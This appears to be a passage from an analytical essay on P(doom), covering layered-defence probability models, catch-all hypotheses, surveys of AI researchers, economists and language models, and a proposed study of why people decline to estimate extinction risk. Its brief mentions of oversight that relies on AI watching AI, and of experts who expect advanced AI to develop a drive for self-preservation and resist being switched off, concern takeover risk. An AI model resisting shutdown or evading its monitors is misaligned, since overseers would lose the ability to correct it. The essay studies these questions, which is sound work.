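In the second row, Grossi supposes that half of the 50% chance of successful oversight comes from using AI to watch AI. That method can't work if alignment has failed, so oversight then has only a 25% chance of success. He says this raises the probability of catastrophe by roughly 33%, but going from 6.25% to 9.375% is an increase of 50%. In the next row, he divides oversight into three equally probable kinds, only one of which is still available, and the probability of catastrophe is 67% higher than the original 6.25%.

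These assumptions don't fit together well. If oversight by AI works exactly when alignment does, it should have the same 50% chance as alignment, but Grossi's division gives it 25%. The original model also defined the 50% for oversight as its chance of working after alignment has failed, so Grossi didn't need to reduce it again. Grossi is still right that "50% for each layer" isn't a neutral starting point, because the result depends on how someone describes the layers.

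The last two rows are more troubling. Cappelen and colleagues suggest allowing for other ways humanity might survive. This is a catch-all hypothesis, which says that something not yet on the list is true. Giving it a 50% chance halves the probability of catastrophe. But if it covers four separate ways of surviving, each with a 50% chance, the probability falls to a sixteenth of the original. Nobody knows how many unlisted ways there are, or whether the failure of one would make others more likely to fail. Grossi concludes that there is probably no sensible basis for any overall number or even a range, only for a probability conditional on what the catch-all contains.

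He considers only unlisted ways to survive, but there may also be unlisted ways to die. If the futures that are safe in the model each carry a 5% chance of some unlisted catastrophe, the original 6.25% rises to 10.9%. The catch-all can therefore raise or lower the number.

People can learn which of two listed hypotheses is better without knowing how probable either is. Suppose that, given the evidence, one is three times as probable as the other. If the catch-all hypothesis has a probability of 20%, the two have 60% and 20%, and if it has 60%, they have 30% and 10%. Knowing the odds between them is often enough for a scientist choosing what to test next, but not for somebody who wants to know the probability of extinction.

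Grossi's other worry is that protective measures affect each other. Suppose humanity tries to ban research into powerful AI and fails. Someone may build it anyway, while the people who might have learned to control it have lost their funding. As an invented example, suppose that without an attempted ban, the other three layers each have a 50% chance of preventing catastrophe, so the probability of catastrophe is 12.5%. Now suppose an attempted ban has a 50% chance of success, but a failed attempt reduces the chances of alignment and oversight working to 25% each. The probability of catastrophe becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 14%, so adding a layer that works half the time slightly increases the risk.

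### Events that nobody has imagined

Knight's manufacturer didn't know how probable success was, but knew what success and failure would look like. *Dark Speculation* argues that the most advanced AI systems present a deeper problem, because analysts can't list the events that need probabilities. With a new medicine, doctors may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to test for it. Developing the vocabulary and reporting systems needed to count such harms took more than a century, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

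The paper divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. It proposes that one group write detailed scenarios, to move events out of the unimagined category, while insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. Suppose that a kind of accident costing $1 billion happens once a decade. An analyst who looks only at history will expect losses of $100 million a year. If the underwriters give an imagined disaster costing $500 billion a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the total expected loss rises to $600 million a year. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) makes a similar case for building scenarios and estimating how likely they are.

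The American government's terrorism insurance programme offers a partial precedent. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded on a particular street corner in Atlanta in specified wind conditions. But it did not ask them how probable the attack was. Detailed scenarios help much more with costs than with probabilities, and the underwriters' figure of 1 in 1,000 would still be a judgement. Some events will also remain unimagined, and writing scenarios can do little about them beyond reducing their number by an unknown amount.

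Still, the exercise may temper pessimism as well as complacency. Someone who has to write down each step of a catastrophe, including what people would do to stop it, may find it less probable than it first seemed.

### Doubting one's own model

In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, Ngo considers including doubt about whether we understand a question in the probability we give. Someone wondering two centuries ago which science would be advancing fastest in 2023 would not have thought of computer science. Likewise, someone today may be unable to imagine humans and aliens ever cooperating, but sensibly give it a chance of 10% or 30% because the subject is so unfamiliar. Ngo suggests judging how much doubt to include by the kind of evidence behind a model, such as how many successful predictions it has made. The clearest report would give separate percentages for yes, no and not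 understanding the question well enough. In practice, Ngo admits, people often add the last percentage to whichever answer they regard as the default.

A commenter pointed out that doubting a pessimistic model is reassuring only if your fallback opinion is reassuring. The calculation is the same as for Knight's manufacturer:

stated credence = trust in the model × the model's probability + (1 − trust) × fallback probability

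Suppose your model implies a 90% chance of extinction and you have 60% trust in it. If your fallback, the probability you would use if you set the model aside, is 1%, your credence should be about 54%. If your fallback is 93%, your credence should be about 91%, so doubting the model makes you slightly more pessimistic. The two fallbacks come from Alexander's rival reference classes, inventions and successor species. Doubt can also raise a low estimate. If your model implies only a 1% chance, the same trust and a fallback of 93% give about 38%.

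Another commenter went further and said that being unable to predict how AI will develop made them more worried, because it is hard to make something safe if you can't foresee what it will do. An optimist can reply that most new technologies were unpredictable and turned out well. Adjusting a credence to allow for the chance that the model is wrong is good practice, but it doesn't settle this disagreement, which is about what to expect when no model works.

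### Agreement without feedback

In November 2026, Kauk reported the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to a survey question about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question ranged from 0% to 70%. The models' estimates of extinction have never been corrected by outcomes, as a weather forecaster's are, so their closer agreement may not be the convergence that Bayesians hope for. The models learned from much of the same text, which probably included published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk doesn't regard the answers as independent judgements, and they are much weaker evidence than 241 independent estimates would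 be. More expensive models gave somewhat higher probabilities, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, which might reflect greater understanding or just different training. To test how much the answers depend on published estimates, researchers could train models without those estimates and see whether the median is still about 10%.

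## Does training explain who states a probability?

Education is one possible explanation for the dispute over P(doom). People may learn a view of probability from a statistics course, an economics textbook or a blog, and that view may determine whether they will state a probability of extinction. The explanation fails if training doesn't shape people's view of probability, or if that view doesn't affect what they are willing to say. If it is right, people with the same training should mostly behave alike. Bayesians should state numbers, and economists should decline, at least if they follow Knight more than Savage.

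The hypothesis is about whether people give a number, not how high it is. Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, but Hinton told CNN 10% to 20%, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists LeCun at 0%. They disagree about AI, but both gave a number. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are also computer scientists, are harder for the hypothesis to explain, because they think nobody has a number good enough to guide policy.

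### What 1,321 numbers can hide

The largest body of evidence is a survey that Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran in October 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, reaching 18,459 working email addresses and getting 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Each respondent received one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

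| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Answers to the question in the top row ranged from 0% to 100%, so similar training evidently doesn't produce similar estimates. But it does seem to make people similarly willing to state a probability, since 2,637 of the 2,778 respondents (95%) gave a number.

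But the survey was badly suited to finding people who refuse to give a number. The question asked for one, and Grace and colleagues removed non-numerical answers unless the meaning was clear, so somebody who typed "nobody can know this" would be missing from the table. Also, 85% of the researchers invited never replied. The share of those invited who were willing to give a number could therefore be anywhere from 14%, if all the researchers who didn't reply would have refused, to over 99%, if none of them would have.

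The true share is unlikely to be near the bottom of that range, because people ignore surveys for many reasons. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's lead organiser, Katja Grace, also gives reasons to doubt that many left in protest. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but extinction didn't come up until the third page, and many of them had probably left by then. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Grace's main concern was whether people worried about extinction dominated the results, and this is good evidence that they didn't. It doesn't show how many respondents gave a probability despite distrusting such numbers.

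Masrani, who rejects credences about superintelligent AI, may be an example. Grace and colleagues list him among the participants they thank, along with Bengio, but the answers are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether he gave a number. In an earlier survey, for Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom and Müller asked the hundred most-cited people in AI to take part "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise "futile or misguided". They reproduce the invitation in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). Readers of the results couldn't tell which answers came from sceptics.

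Typing a number is also weak evidence that someone has a settled credence. Extinction because people can't control AI is one kind of extinction by AI, so it can't be more probable than extinction by AI in general. Yet the researchers asked about control gave answers with a higher median and mean than those asked about AI in general, as a smaller sample had in 2022. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily broke the probability axioms, but random assignment should have made the groups similar. Another 196 participants, about 7%, did break the axioms by giving probabilities that fell over time, such as a lower probability that AI would reach a milestone within twenty years than within ten.

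People also give estimates they have little confidence in. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience at a Harvard book talk to choose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment. Before the talk, the 89 people who completed both surveys rated their confidence in their answers at an average of 2.72 on a scale from 1 ("pure guess") to 5. The 25 people from universities did not differ significantly from the rest.

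AI Impacts ran its survey of researchers again in 2024, and the *FAQ* describes the results as "coming soon". In November 2026 Kauk still used the 2023 answers as the human comparison, and those answers may well be out of date. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, although the median probability of extinction stayed at 5%.

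### Bayesians who decline and economists who answer

Not all Bayesians state numbers. Masrani, who works on Bayesian methods, is one exception, and Yudkowsky was another in 2008, when he advised against stating them in most cases. Nobody knows how common such exceptions are, so these cases don't show whether Bayesians give numbers more often than other people. Grace and colleagues don't report what their respondents thought a probability was, and a Bayesian statistician who has never published a P(doom) may have refused to give one or may never have considered the question.

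The evidence about economists is better. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026 about three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave this scenario a 14% probability, a moderate one 47% and a slow one 39%. If progress is rapid, their median forecast for annual American economic growth in the late 2040s was 3.5%, and they typically gave a 10% chance that growth would be below 1% and a 10% chance that it would be above 7%.

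This is subjective Bayesianism in practice. Karger and colleagues checked that each person's probabilities for the scenarios added up to 1, and contacted people whose forecasts were inconsistent so that they could revise them. *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, called the results "the best set of estimates we have". Cowen, who recommended radical agnosticism about AI in 2023, writes the blog with the economist Alex Tabarrok.

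Profession made little difference to the estimates. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6% and members of the public gave it 18.1%, but estimates varied much more within each group than between them. The 401 members of the public also show that people can state a probability for a one-off event without special training, since few of them can have studied de Finetti's work on probability.

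However, economists who dislike forecasting were probably less likely to take part. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts of all kinds and offered them $100 an hour for five to ten hours of work. Ninety economists finished, 69 met the criteria, and only two of the 69 were in the category for well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates.

The question behind the 14% asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge to be the best match for the world in 2030, so the figure isn't quite a probability of rapid progress, either. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes confusion over a similar question in another project. The institute had reported a result as a plain probability, but after a reader complained, it changed the wording to say that the average expert thought 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario.

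The economists' main forecasts covered AI progress, growth, work, inequality and policy, not extinction. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* lists existential risk among the reasons some of them gave for thinking growth could be extreme. Andrew Leigh, an economist and a member of the Australian government, said in a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that economists neglect human extinction. He thinks their tools suit small changes and risks with a price, and that they are "less comfortable with low-probability events of enormous scale", especially when the probabilities are uncertain.

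Leigh's remark is one insider's impression, but *The Economics of p(doom)* fits it well. The paper divides P(doom) into four parts, lists values for them that would produce various experts' estimates, and considers how much a social planner should pay to remove the danger. It gives no forecast of its own because of the great uncertainty. Economists are therefore willing to give probabilities for one-off events, contrary to the prediction, but may be reluctant to give one for extinction.

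### Beliefs about AI

People might also disagree about P(doom) because they disagree about AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. They rated their familiarity with four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. They also rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, before and after reading a passage chosen at random from four.

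The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and thought of future AI as more like a species than a tool. This split closely resembles Alexander's choice between inventions and successor species as the reference class.

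Field also found that many experts didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. For example, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. People familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their overseers, were less likely than the others to agree that we can always turn AI off (15% compared with 41%). Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

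That conclusion is too strong for the data. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. People who are already worried about AI are more likely to read about AI safety, which would produce the same correlation. The passages had no clear effect on anyone's opinions. The published averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests only seven of them rated the statements.

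Kestin and Soares did see opinions change. Their audience's mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% after about an hour of talks and discussion, and the increase was largest among people who had known only a little about the subject. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and had just listened to one of its authors.

Despite its title, Field's paper reports no P(doom) figures, and the survey didn't ask what respondents thought a probability was. The paper helps to explain why one researcher might say 1% and another 50%, but not why somebody would refuse to answer. The forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected have the same limitation, because all the forecasters had already agreed to give numbers. Only 5.2% of the variance lay between the scenarios for AI progress, so the forecasters disagreed mainly about what capable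 AI would do to the economy.

### Norms, reputation and politics

Among rationalists, the habit of stating probabilities seems to come more from the community than from formal training. Yudkowsky is self-taught and Alexander is a psychiatrist, so neither is likely to have learned it on a statistics degree. Scribner notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of extinction, but that insiders usually express their estimates as a P(doom). Someone who joins a group where everybody gives a number will probably feel some pressure to give one too. If reading Jaynes counts as training, however, the two explanations are hard to separate, because most members found such books through the community.

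Stating a number can also damage a person's reputation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw Hubinger's post about a risk of more than 10% as either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing". Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public in an offering that could value it at $2 trillion. A researcher at another company might reasonably conclude that saying nothing is safer. An anonymous survey removes most of that risk, which may be one reason almost everybody in the 2023 survey answered. But that survey also asked for a number, so it can't show how much anonymity mattered.

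Publicity may affect the estimates themselves. *Existential risk from AI survey results* is an older survey of people working on AI risk. In a discussion of it, its organiser speculated that attaching names to estimates might favour lower ones.

Other people object to what a number might be used for. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in the 2023 survey and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected to what the questions promote, and a convinced Bayesian could share that objection. In 2024, AI Impacts let people who didn't want to take its survey say why. Only twelve did, and two of them said they wanted to avoid consequences they expected from such research. One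 was concerned about campaigns to slow AI down, and the other about long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems".

Narayanan and Kapoor provide the clearest evidence that a number's use matters separately from its meaning, because their conclusion is only about public policy. Asking people only "Will you give a P(doom)?" would miss this distinction.

Selection is the hardest of these explanations to tell apart from training, because either could lead people in the same field to share a habit. Someone who enjoys putting numbers on beliefs may choose to work in forecasting or AI safety for that reason. Selection clearly affects how high the numbers are. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a forecasting survey in which three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of "extremely bad" outcomes from AI that can match people at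 every task. Only 38% of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* points out that people who worry about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a "summit on existential security". To separate selection from training, researchers would need to know what people thought before they entered the field.

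### A study that could separate the explanations

A better study would record each participant's training, interpretation of probability and willingness to answer. It could recruit statisticians, machine-learning researchers, economists and readers of LessWrong, and ask about their education and which communities they belong to. It could find out how they interpret probability by asking about cases instead of labels, such as whether a coin that has already landed under someone's hand has a probability of heads, or whether von Mises's Mr. X has a probability of dying this year. These questions should be asked on a different day from the question about extinction, so that people don't adjust one answer to fit the other.

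The form should let people give a number, give a range or say that no number is justified, and ask those who decline for their reason. The researchers would randomly assign people to different versions. Some people would answer about extinction by AI, others about a different one-off event, such as the collapse of a particular treaty by 2040. The form would tell some people that their names will appear beside their answers, and some that a government will use the results to decide on regulation.

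| If the main cause is | Refusals should |
|---|---|
| Training, through a view of probability | differ between fields for every one-off event, but much less among people who share a view of probability |
| Community norms | depend on which community people belong to, even when their training is the same |
| Reputation | become more common when names will appear |
| Use in policy | become more common when the question mentions regulation |
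| Beliefs about AI | be common for AI but not for the treaty, and depend on whether people see AI as a tool or an agent |

This would take a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 20% to 30%, with the usual 5% rate of false alarms, the researchers would need about 300 people in every field for each of the two wordings. Karger and colleagues ended up with 69 economists.

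Randomizing the wording of the questions would show whether names or policy affect people's willingness to state a probability. It couldn't show whether their view of probability does, because researchers can't assign views at random. Randomly assigning what people are taught would come closer. A university that runs both a Bayesian and a frequentist version of its introductory statistics course could assign students to one by lottery and ask them the same questions before and after. The lottery would also avoid the selection bias that arises when students choose their own training.

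A small part of this would be easy to do now. AI Impacts already randomly assigns researchers different versions of its extinction question. It could add a version with a box for "I don't think a number is justified" and count how many people tick it.
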